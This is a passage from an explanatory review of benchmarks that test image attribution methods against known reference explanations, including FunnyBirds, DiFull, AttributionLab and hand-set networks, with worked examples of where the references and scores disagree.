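BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the image separately and combines the results with a linear classifier, got the best overall score, 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this structure suits an attribution map. It also suits the reference, because removing a part from the image affects only the patches that contain some of it. A lower score on another network could mean that the attribution method is wrong, or that the network combines parts in ways that one number per part can't describe.

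The measurements are fairly stable. Retraining three of the networks changed the overall scores by at most 0.039, and *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reproduced the single-deletion scores for RISE to within 0.005 on all three networks. Researchers still use the dataset. For example, *ConEx* (2026) applies the single-deletion and sufficient-parts tests to a new method.

### Parts that replace or reinforce each other

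Removing one part at a time misses redundant parts, as in the classifier that needs only the bill or the plumage. A simple count suggests that redundancy is common in FunnyBirds. A bird with one part missing fits a second class only if that class differs from it in exactly that part. Each bird has 3 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 21 such neighbours among the other 2,591 possible birds. The chance that none of the 49 other classes is a neighbour is about

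(1 − 21/2591)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.67

In about two thirds of the classes, any four parts are enough to identify the bird, so the training target stays at 100% whichever part is missing. A network that learned these targets perfectly would give the same probabilities after any one part was removed. Its class score could still fall, but the targets don't determine by how much.

The tests can contradict each other when one part can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose a complete bird has a score of 10. Removing the wings or the tail lowers it to 9.6, but removing both lowers it to 2. Removing the eyes lowers it to 9. Single deletion therefore ranks the eyes first, although removing the wings and tail together lowers the score by eight points. The irrelevant-parts test counts the wings and the tail as unimportant, because each removal lowers the score by only 4%, and penalises a method for listing them.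 The test that removes all listed parts together would probably reward the same list.

Parts that work together cause a different error. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes an image classifier whose score consists of a term for each part and a term for each pair of parts. A part's share of the score is its own term plus half of every pair term that includes it. Removing the part, however, eliminates the whole of those pair terms. In a simplified version, let the wings contribute 3, the tail 2, the eyes 5.5, and the combination of wings and tail another 4:

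| Part | Share of the score | Fall in the score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Wings | 5 | 7 |
| Tail | 4 | 6 |

The shares add up to the full score of 14.5 and are the exact Shapley values. But the two columns rank the parts differently, with a correlation of −0.5, so a method that calculated Shapley values perfectly would do worse than a random order when judged by single deletion.

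Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference treats each part as acting separately, which may not be true of the real network. They argue that the network is already its own complete explanation, and that any explanation simple enough to understand has to leave something out. That is fair, but their dataset allows a better approximation with little extra computation. Five parts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, all of which occur in training. Scoring 32 images per bird would give exact Shapley values and show which parts can replace each other. In the example where the wings and tail are redundant, each would get ½(0.4 + 7.6) = 4 points if the other parts stay in place.

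### Silhouettes, time series and tables

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to three other kinds of data. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Data | What the model receives | What the experimenter changes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | The bird's shape in white on black | Turns one part's pixels black | 0.89 |
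| Time series | The distance from the bird's centre to each point along its outline | Removes one part from the image and traces the outline again | 0.63 |
| Tables | Three numbers from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01 | Lowers one number by 0.01 | 0.98 |

Three of the 50 classes differed from others only in colour, so the silhouettes have 47 classes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rightly say that the model's low accuracy on time series doesn't invalidate the reference, because the reference comes from the model's own outputs.

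They compare an explanation *e* with the reference *g* by adding up the smaller of the two values for each component, Σⱼ min(*e*ⱼ, *g*ⱼ). If each set of values adds up to 1, an explanation identical to the reference scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
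| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |

On silhouettes, the average scores are low and close together, but scores vary widely between images. The gradient's scores average 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.49, so many images must have scored near 0 and others near 1.

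Another measure tests whether a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and it almost reverses the order. LIME gets 0.93 and the gradient gets 0.50, which is chance level. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into regions along visible edges, so they can easily separate the bird from the background without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

The reference gives every pixel in a part the same value, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison can penalise a correct map. If a network recognises a tail of 100 pixels by the 20 at its tip, the reference gives each tail pixel 0.01, and a correct map has a similarity to the reference of only 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. FunnyBirds avoids this by adding up the attribution inside each part, but then a map that highlights the tip gets the same score as one that highlights the base.

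The removals are also less clean than in the rendered images. Turning an eye's pixels black makes a hole in the silhouette's head, whereas the rendered bird would show the head behind the eye. In the time series, a bird without wings has an outline of a different length, so everything after the wings shifts in the sequence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same centre for both versions, which keeps the distances comparable but doesn't prevent the shift.

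### A small step is almost a gradient

The plain gradient's score of 0.98 on tables probably reflects how the reference is built more than how good the method is. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition of removal as lowering a feature by 0.01. That changes the output by about 0.01 times the derivative with respect to the feature. Scaling the values to add up to 1 cancels the factor of 0.01, so the reference is nearly the gradient.

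Their labels show how much this matters. An example is positive if

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6

Take the sum on the left as the model's score, and let the input be (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). The score is 0.66. The table divides the credit in three ways:

| Measure | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the feature by 0.01 | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Gradient | 19% | 59% | 22% |
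| Setting the feature to zero | 75% | 12% | 13% |

The first feature supplies three quarters of the score, but its curve is almost flat at 0.9, so a small step there hardly changes the score. The gradient has a similarity of 0.99 to the small-step reference. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, shown in the last row, has a similarity of only 0.45, although it divides the score correctly for that baseline.

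*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for the same linear model, the explanation methods that do best on a deletion test depend on how the test removes features. If the test replaces features with zero, the best methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion. If it adds random noise to them, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

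Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose the small step because it needs no baseline and always produces a valid input. The step is a reasonable reference for sensitivity, but we can't use it to check whether integrated gradients correctly measures each feature's contribution.

### Why photographs resist clean removal

A photograph doesn't show what is behind a bird's wing, so an experimenter who removes the wing has to invent something to put there. Picard and colleagues compared 11 ways of filling the gap, including black, blur and noise. Fills that removed more evidence also made the images less like those the network was trained on. Even when the fill covered the whole image, the network often predicted a class with confidence.

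A generative model can fill the gap more naturally, but it may restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If an experimenter removes the snow, the generative model will probably fill the gap with more snow. The network's husky score then stays the same, so the snow seems not to matter. Removing the dog would also add snow, and might even raise the score.

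The choice of fill can also change which parts seem important. Lei You tested a ranking of parts by how much removing each one changed the score. When the reference used FunnyBirds' own removals, the ranking matched it perfectly on VGG16 and almost perfectly on ViT-B/16, as expected, because the two are nearly the same measurement. When the reference filled the gap by inpainting or with background texture, the correlation averaged 0.32 over three networks. Some of that disagreement may arise because the new fills differ from what the networks saw in training.

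Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted their approach to ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into a fixed grid of 16 patches and trained the networks further with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. They used a grid rather than object outlines because a bird-shaped hole would itself reveal the class.

The extra training barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on complete images, from 76% to 77%. With the most damaging patch blanked out in each image, accuracy rose from 42% before the extra training to 54% after. So some of the original drop probably came from the unfamiliar blank patch, although the network may also have learned to rely more on the rest of the image.

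This makes the removals familiar to the network, but the network being explained is then slightly different from the original. A patch may contain half a wing and some sky, and the test can't show which mattered. Smaller patches help little, because with 64 patches most methods had rank correlations between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare. Hesse and colleagues also remove only one patch at a time, so an object that covers several patches can seem unimportant in each.

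The same problem arises across the frames of a video. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that use ultrasound clips to estimate how well a heart pumps. Removing the ventricle from the two frames that experts had annotated and removing it from the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model used it. After the first removal, the ventricle is still visible in the other frames, so testing whether the model uses it at all requires removing it from every frame.

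## Can a network be built so that its correct explanation is known?

Removing part of an image is a fair test of a trained network only if training prepared the network for such gaps. Researchers can avoid this problem by cutting connections so that certain pixels cannot affect a given score, or by setting every weight by hand so that they know how the network reaches its answer.

### Cutting off part of the image

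*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) began with an existing test, the grid pointing game. The experimenter places four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and gives the grid to an ordinary classifier. The score for each class is the share of its positive attribution that falls in its own cell. An attribution map confined to the right cell scores 1, and one spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

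The game assumes that the network finds evidence for a class only in the matching cell. To make this more likely, Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Even so, in one grid with two kinds of dog, the dog in the lower right affected the score for the dog in the upper left. A map that correctly marked both dogs would have lost points.

Their own test, DiFull, disconnects the cells from each other. A convolutional classifier normally turns the whole image into grids of features, classifies each position and averages the results into one score per class. In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. The top left photograph's score therefore can't depend on any pixel in the other three cells, so any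 attribution to those pixels is wrong. Blacking out the other cells wouldn't guarantee this, because the network could still respond to the black squares.

Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. A method that marks whatever looks typical of the class will mark both, although only one can affect the score.

A companion test, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid. Features near a border can then contain information from the neighbouring cell, so a little attribution across the border may be correct. The results were similar to DiFull's.

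### Which methods credit disconnected pixels

Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each test, using VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. On DiFull, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input were almost perfect. This was nearly guaranteed because the gradient of a score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Guided backpropagation benefits from this as much as the other methods do, even though its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

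Grad-CAM often marked both photographs of the repeated class. It averages the gradient over the whole feature grid before multiplying by the features, which loses the gradient's position. For example, suppose one feature is 2 in the top left and bottom right cells and 0 in the others. The gradient of the top left score is 0.4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average over the four cells is 0.1. Grad-CAM then gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to both photographs, and only half of the attribution is in the correct cell. Multiplying position by position would give 0.8 to the top left cell and 0 to the bottom right cell.

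RISE, which hides random regions, also did poorly. For example, a grid might have one pixel per cell, each visible in half of the masks, and a score of 0.8 when the top left pixel is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. RISE gives each pixel the average score over the masks that show it. The top left pixel gets 0.8, but each disconnected pixel gets 0.5, so only 35% of the attribution is in the right cell. More masks would not change these averages, but subtracting the average score over all masks would bring the disconnected pixels to zero.

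DiFull can't test whether a map is correct inside the connected top left cell. A method that filled that cell with random values and left the rest of the map blank would get a perfect score, so Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

Rao and colleagues also point out that many comparisons between methods are unfair. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients usually explains all of it. When both were applied at the last convolutional layer, they did about equally well on the ordinary grid. Blurring the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients also raised their scores on that grid, in one case above Grad-CAM's. On DiFull, the same blurring slightly lowered the scores because it spread attribution into neighboring cells that could not have affected the output being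 explained.

### Two networks with the same output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the tests to five deeper networks and found the same trends. They also added layer-wise relevance propagation, which did best overall on the ordinary grid. Its performance depended heavily on the rule for passing credit backwards, and the best version follows only positive contributions through the convolutional layers.

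They then added a layer with two extra units to show how that version can fail completely. Both units sum the features of the disconnected cells, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. The two sums cancel in the next layer, so the network's output does not change for any image.

For instance, if the connected cell contributes 3 to a unit and the disconnected cells sum to 100, the unit still receives 3 + 100 − 100 = 3. A rule that follows only positive contributions splits the credit 3 to 100, so 97% goes to cells that can't affect the score. In the modified VGG19, nearly all of the attribution moved to the disconnected cells. This artificial example proves that the rule can credit pixels that have no influence, but it doesn't show whether trained networks contain cancellations on that scale.

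### A network that counts colours

DiFull keeps the trained weights, so the correct explanation inside the connected cell is still unknown. For AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set all the weights by hand. Their main network takes an image with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background and outputs which of the four colours has the most pixels. About half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour.

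The network has to recognise exact colours, which it does with ReLU units. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, the following combination is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise:

above(*x*, *i*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1))

Two of these make a detector for a single number *n*:

equal(*x*, *n*) = ReLU(above(*x*, *n* − 1) − above(*x*, *n*))

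A pixel's colour consists of a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The detector for a target colour (*R*, *G*, *B*) is

colour(*r*, *g*, *b*) = ReLU(equal(*r*, *R*) + equal(*g*, *G*) + equal(*b*, *B*) − 2)

Suppose the target is orange (255, 127, 0) and a pixel has exactly that colour. For green, above(127, 126) is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and above(127, 127) is ReLU(0 − 0) = 0, so equal(127, 127) is 1. Red and blue also match, so the colour detector outputs 3 − 2 = 1. If the pixel's green value were 128, both "above" terms would be 1, their difference would be 0, and the detector would output 2 − 2 = 0, although no one could see the difference between the two pixels.

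Convolutional layers then add up the detectors' outputs, so the score for each colour is the number of pixels of that colour. Softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to imitate how trained networks respond to unfamiliar images. They added channels that switch on for any colour other than the four targets and the background, and connected them to the counting layers with random weights. These channels stay off for the intended images, but a single black pixel activates them.

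The network is designed to be sensitive, meaning that adding or removing any relevant pixel changes the output, and symmetric, meaning that every relevant pixel changes it equally. The reference explanation therefore gives 1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background.

### How the methods did

Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of a map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the attribution on relevant pixels divided by the reference attribution, and combined them in an F1 score. For example, an image might have 100 relevant pixels, each with a reference value of 1. If a map gives 1 to half of them, 0.2 to the other half, and 0.2 to 100 background pixels, its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67.

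A method fails if its F1 is below 0.5. Developers present most attribution methods as suitable for any network of a given kind, so failing on one such network refutes that claim. A pass shows only that the method works on this network.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Black baseline | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | True background colour as baseline | Passes |
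| Occlusion | Black patch | Fails |
| Occlusion | Patch in the true background colour | Passes |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring the sign of attributions | Passes |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels alone | Fails |
| LIME | Regions from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fails |
| LIME | Regions from the Quickshift algorithm | Passes, but fails at a threshold of 0.6 |
| LIME | Regions from Segment Anything | Passes, also at 0.6 |
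| Grad-CAM | Positive pixels, with a blurred reference | Passes |

The background colour is (20, 20, 20), which looks almost black. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so every background pixel gets exactly zero when the baseline is the true background colour. With a black baseline, the difference is 20 in each colour channel, and those pixels received positive or negative values apparently at random.

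DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline, which may account for some of these errors. On an ImageNet network, DeepSHAP also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This looks like the same fault, but nobody knows the correct signs for that network.

LIME's maps can't be finer than the regions it uses. If a region matched a patch exactly, half of its pixels would still be background, so even a perfect choice of regions would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects, came closest to this.

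The F1 score is also lower for uneven maps, because Zhang and colleagues first divide each map by its largest value. Suppose a map marked only the 100 relevant pixels, giving 99 of them the same value and the last one ten times as much. It would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.11, so it would fail with an F1 of 0.2.

### What the reference takes for granted

Even if we know every weight, we still have to define "absent". In the reference, the background gets zero because the background colour counts as the absence of a patch. But black activates the channels for unfamiliar colours, so this network's output for an all-black image differs from its output for a plain grey one. If black counts as "absent" instead, the background pixels did contribute to the change in output, and integrated gradients may have divided that change correctly.

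Zhang and colleagues therefore showed that the method is very sensitive to its baseline, not that it miscalculates. Another of their networks supports this reading. It counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. Integrated gradients with a black baseline was close to perfect on this network.

The reference also depends on which output a method explains. Symmetry holds for the counts, since each orange pixel adds exactly 1 to the score for orange and pixels of other colours add nothing. The −1 values make sense only for the probability after softmax, where symmetry fails. On an empty background, each of the four colours has a probability of 25%. Adding one orange pixel raises the probability of orange to 47.5%, while adding a blue pixel lowers it to 17.5%. The orange pixel changes the probability three times as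 much as the blue one, but their reference values are the same size.

In a full image the difference can be much larger. If the counts are 1,000, 990, 500 and 400, removing a pixel of the third colour has practically no effect on the winner's probability, because that colour is 500 pixels behind. An exact occlusion map of the probability would be blank on that colour's patch, and an exact occlusion map of the winning count would be blank on all three losing patches. The reference reliably identifies the background and the sign of each colour's effect, but it isn't an exact list of contributions to either output.

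### Testing the deletion tests

A known answer also makes it possible to test the evaluation measures. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by F1 score, then ranked them again with three measures that need no reference: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output follows their total attribution. They report these rank correlations with the reference:

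| Measure | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours | Network that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three measures used black pixels as replacements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network's response to these unfamiliar pixels makes the measures unreliable. This is the usual objection to deletion tests on trained networks.

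The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Recalculating the correlations from the rankings in the appendix gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the network that reacts to unfamiliar colours, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the other network. The direction is the same, but the two columns use different references. The F1 scores in the left column count only pixels of the winning colour, while those in the right column count all four colours. This difference alone can change the ranking, because a method that marks only the winning colour misses the other three in the right column.

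The deletion test ranked the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so the whole difference for deletion comes from the F1 rankings. The insertion rankings differ mainly in one method, DeepSHAP, which moved from last place to first. With only eight methods, correlations between unrelated rankings also vary by nearly 0.4 either way. DeepSHAP's jump suggests that unfamiliar pixels can disturb a deletion test, but this experiment doesn't show that they usually do.

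Softmax may be another reason the measures disagree with the reference. Because the class scores are raw pixel counts, a lead of five pixels over each of the other colours gives a probability of 98%, and a lead of ten gives 99.99%. An insertion curve can therefore reach its maximum after a handful of pixels, and the order of the thousands that follow hardly affects the curve.

### Wiring up logical rules

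The colour counter treats every pixel of a colour alike. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* describes a hand-set convolutional network that needs combinations of features. It recognises small patterns, called concepts, and assigns classes by rules about where the concepts appear. Each unit's output stays between 0 and 1, so simple weights are enough for the logic:

- "A and B" adds the inputs and subtracts 1.
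- "A or B" adds the inputs and subtracts nothing.
- "Not A" subtracts the input from 1.

One of the classes requires a concept at exactly one of two positions. If the concept is present at A and absent at B, "A or B" outputs 1, "A and B" outputs 0, and the class score is 1. Adding the concept at B would reduce the score to 0, so its absence at B matters. But B's pixels are black, so gradient times input multiplies their gradient by zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also assigns them zero. Only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME attributed anything to B, and DeconvNet did so for the wrong reason, because it followed the positive path through "A or B" and ignored the negative path through "A and B", which is what makes B's absence matter.

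Another class requires the concept to be missing from four positions, and none of the methods fully explained it. When a position is empty, the units for that concept are switched off, and many methods stop at such units when they pass credit backwards through the network. To explain this class fully, a method would have to compare the image with one that contains the concept, but most methods compare it with a blank image.

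On an overall measure from 0 to 1, integrated gradients scored 0.94, gradient times input 0.90, SmoothGrad 0.67, guided backpropagation 0.63, Grad-CAM 0.46 and LIME 0.41. The black background again suits integrated gradients.

The reference also includes a rule for dividing credit. Under "and", both inputs get full credit, while under "or", the active inputs share it. Suppose a class needs A together with either B or C, and all three are present. The rule gives A 1 and B and C ½ each. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, or 1, ¼ and ¼ when scaled so that A gets 1. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore lose points. Even when hand-set weights determine what the network computes, researchers must still choose how to share credit among interacting features.

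Three of the people behind that network developed the idea further. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, which they presented at a conference in August 2026, provide hand-set vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. They report four findings:

- Methods differ in how well they explain pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it.
- Methods highlight every instance of a concept, even when only some of them affect the output.
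- Methods explain non-linear relationships between input and output incorrectly.
- Methods don't show that an image belongs to a class because a feature is absent.

The second finding matches Grad-CAM's behaviour on DiFull, which was caused by its averaging of gradients. Grad-CAM behaves the same way on the earlier convolutional network, because the network's last layers filter out concepts in the wrong position after Grad-CAM has highlighted them. The fourth finding follows partly from definition, because a method that compares the image with a blank one cannot credit a blank area.

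### Small networks as unit tests

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of software at a time. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution methods. It pairs networks whose weights are set by hand with tables of artificial data, and each pair isolates one kind of behaviour.

In one pair, one feature can cancel another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that treats a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In another pair, zero is a meaningful value, like a heart rate of zero, and a method that multiplies by the input would assign no importance to the most alarming reading. A third pair has features that add the same amount to every class score. These additions don't change the softmax probabilities, so Lee and colleagues expect a perfect method to assign the features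 no importance. That is right only if the method explains the probability and not a single class score.

An exact reference is particularly useful for exposing software errors, because even a small deviation from the expected numbers needs an explanation. Lee and colleagues found such a discrepancy in a popular library of attribution methods. For images, however, they return to trained networks and use the outline of a pasted shape or dinosaur as the reference. They are appropriately cautious here, writing only that a good method "might" attribute more to the foreground than to the background.

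### Programs compiled into language models

Researchers who study language models have built similar networks. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. A program might count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. Tracr assigns each variable in the program to a known place in the network, so a researcher who claims to have found the part that does the counting can check this against the program.

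Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, is meant to reduce this difference by training each network to follow a known program. The training procedure copies internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and adjusts the weights until the output changes as the program's output would. It also penalises effects from parts of the network that the program doesn't need. The network matches its program less exactly than a compiled network does, because training enforces the match only approximately. Both projects mainly test methods for finding the internal components that perform a task, rather than methods that score input features.

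### The cost of setting weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails in such a controlled setting can't be relied on in harder ones. To support this argument, they gave their networks a conventional form. The network that outputs remainders has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, compared with 10 layers and about 1.2 million weights for a small ResNet. They acknowledge that their network still doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

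The colour detectors show how large the difference can be. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the grey background to the orange pixel (255, 127, 0), and the orange detector stays at zero until the last 0.3% of that line, then jumps to 1. Software estimates the average gradient from a limited number of points, and 50 evenly spaced midpoints would miss the jump. A trained classifier would normally respond to a gradual change of colour over a much wider range. A method could therefore fail on the hand-set network because the detector's response is so steep, which is rare elsewhere, and that failure would be little evidence of how the method performs on photographs.

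Simple functions can also hide differences between methods. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) uses simple functions with known feature importance as a sanity check, but warns that they may be too simple to distinguish the methods, so it adds more complex datasets. For example, several methods give identical answers on a plain weighted sum, so the test can't show which of them would fail on a deep network.

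Lee and colleagues supply trained counterparts for their hand-set networks, so an experimenter can run a method on both versions and measure how much its attributions differ on the same inputs. If the two networks give nearly the same outputs, including on inputs with features removed, a large difference in the attributions would show that the method's result depends on whether the weights were set by hand or learned. If the attributions agree, the hand-set network is a reasonable stand-in for a trained one, at least for that small task.

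## Do the benchmarks agree, and do their verdicts hold for ordinary networks?

Someone who wants to explain an ordinary image classifier can rely on benchmark scores to choose a method only if two conditions hold. The benchmarks must favour the same methods, and a good score on planted objects or hand-set weights must predict good maps for networks trained on photographs.

### Sixteen benchmarks and 32 methods

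Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed sixteen image benchmarks in February 2026 that together had tested 32 explanation methods. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM each appeared in eleven of the benchmarks, and guided backpropagation and LIME each appeared in eight.

Twelve of the sixteen benchmarks use yes-or-no masks, only BAM gives a relative order, and the other three assign graded values. One of those three specifies only the sign of each value. Its network judges whether circles or squares cover more of an image, so the circles' pixels should count in favour of "circles". Only FunnyBirds gets its values by changing the image and measuring the trained network's response. The other fifteen rely on the design of the data or the network.

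Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, tried to verify a reference of this kind. They scattered circles, squares and crosses over each image and computed a target value by weighting the counts of the shapes by 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. They took these weights as the correct importance of the shapes for any network that predicted the target well, and compared them with LIME's attributions. This comparison assumes that LIME is faithful, and they justified that assumption partly by LIME's more than 5,000 citations. But LIME scored only 0.41 out of 1 on the hand-set network that follows logical rules, so its agreement with a reference is weak support for that reference.

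The sixteen benchmarks don't agree on a best method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that this is because performance depends on the network and the dataset. They also note that some methods never come first and may therefore be unreliable, but never coming first is weak evidence of unreliability. If each benchmark had a single winner, at least sixteen of the 32 methods would never come first, however good they were. Also, only 126 of the 512 possible pairs of method and benchmark were tested, and thirteen methods were tested on only one benchmark.

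### Four methods on five benchmarks

The table compares four popular methods on four of these benchmarks and on the hand-set network with logical rules. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Benchmark | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | Strong on all three scores | Marks a patch that barely affects the output | Hardly changes with the dog's relevance | – |
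| SMERF, simple rules | Fair | Good | Poor | – |
| FunnyBirds, ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.81 | – | Close to integrated gradients on the four tests that suit it |
| DiFull | Often credits disconnected pixels | Almost perfect | Almost perfect | – |
| Logical rules | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM does best on BAM, whose large objects suit its coarse maps. It does badly on the network with logical rules, which combines small patterns and has an exact value for each.

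Guided backpropagation does well on DiFull and badly on BAM because a map can avoid disconnected pixels without changing when an object's relevance changes.

Which of two maps is better can depend on the score used to compare them, even for a single image. Suppose an image is a row of ten pixels, and a planted object covers the first four. The network uses only pixel 2, which raises its output by 6, and pixel 3, which lowers it by 2. Map A is coarse and gives 1 to pixels 1 through 5 and 0 to the rest. Map B gives the correct values of 6 and −2 to pixels 2 and 3, but also gives 0.1 to each of the six background pixels.

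| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the object with pixels above half the map's maximum | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Share of positive attribution on the object | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Used pixels with the correct sign | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Background pixels with any attribution | 1 | 6 |

Map A is better on overlap and on the number of false positives, and map B is better on the other two scores.

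Some references have no negative values, although some attribution methods produce them. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses such a reference for drawings of ten types of cell, some of which differ only in their number of tails. If a network treats a second tail as evidence against "cell with one tail", a method loses points for showing this. Hesse and colleagues found in 2024 that the sign of attributions on ImageNet photographs mattered more than researchers had assumed.

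Small choices in scoring can also favour one type of map. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that FunnyBirds widens each part's mask slightly to include its edges before adding up the attribution inside. This helps methods that highlight outlines, because a strict mask would count some of the outline pixels as errors.

### Rankings on ordinary images

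In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022; journal version 2024), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight ordinary datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They scored the methods without a reference explanation, mostly by removing pixels or regions and recording how the network's output changed.

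Most pairs of scores had low correlations. For a given method, the images with the best maps by one score often did not have the best maps by another. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the scores measure different properties, although all but one aim to measure correctness.

The choice of replacement pixels usually mattered less than the choice of score. On ImageNet, deletion with the average colour and deletion with blurred pixels had a correlation of 0.87. Insertion was more sensitive to the replacement pixels, with a correlation of 0.54 between insertion with the average colour and insertion with random values.

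One of the scores tests ordinary networks with a planted object, a patch designed to change the network's answer. It measures how well the highest attributions overlap with the patch. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did significantly better on this score than the other methods. Both produce coarse maps, so the result fits Grad-CAM's success with BAM's large objects. On other scores, methods with finer maps did better.

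The dataset also affected the comparison between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most scores. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on the data a user cares about.

They used a small network for digits and an 18-layer ResNet for large photographs, so either the network or the dataset could explain this reversal. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, varied the two separately. They ranked eight methods with deletion tests on several networks and datasets, and counted two rankings as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

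| What changed between the rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Deleting the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant | 0 of 9 |

For example, guided backpropagation did very well on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet but came third from last on the same type of network trained on photographs of food. The ranking stayed nearly the same at different stages of one network's training. With only eight methods, 0.8 is a hard threshold to reach, so these counts show that rankings often change, but they don't show that the rankings are unrelated.

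More recent work also finds both agreement and disagreement. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) reports that measures of similar properties mostly rank methods alike, but that many methods change rank between scenarios. *DocXEval* (2026) compared measures on models that read documents and found that several faithfulness measures correlated strongly with one another, while two others correlated with none of them. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites chest X-ray research in which the usefulness and repeatability of saliency maps varied with the network's design.

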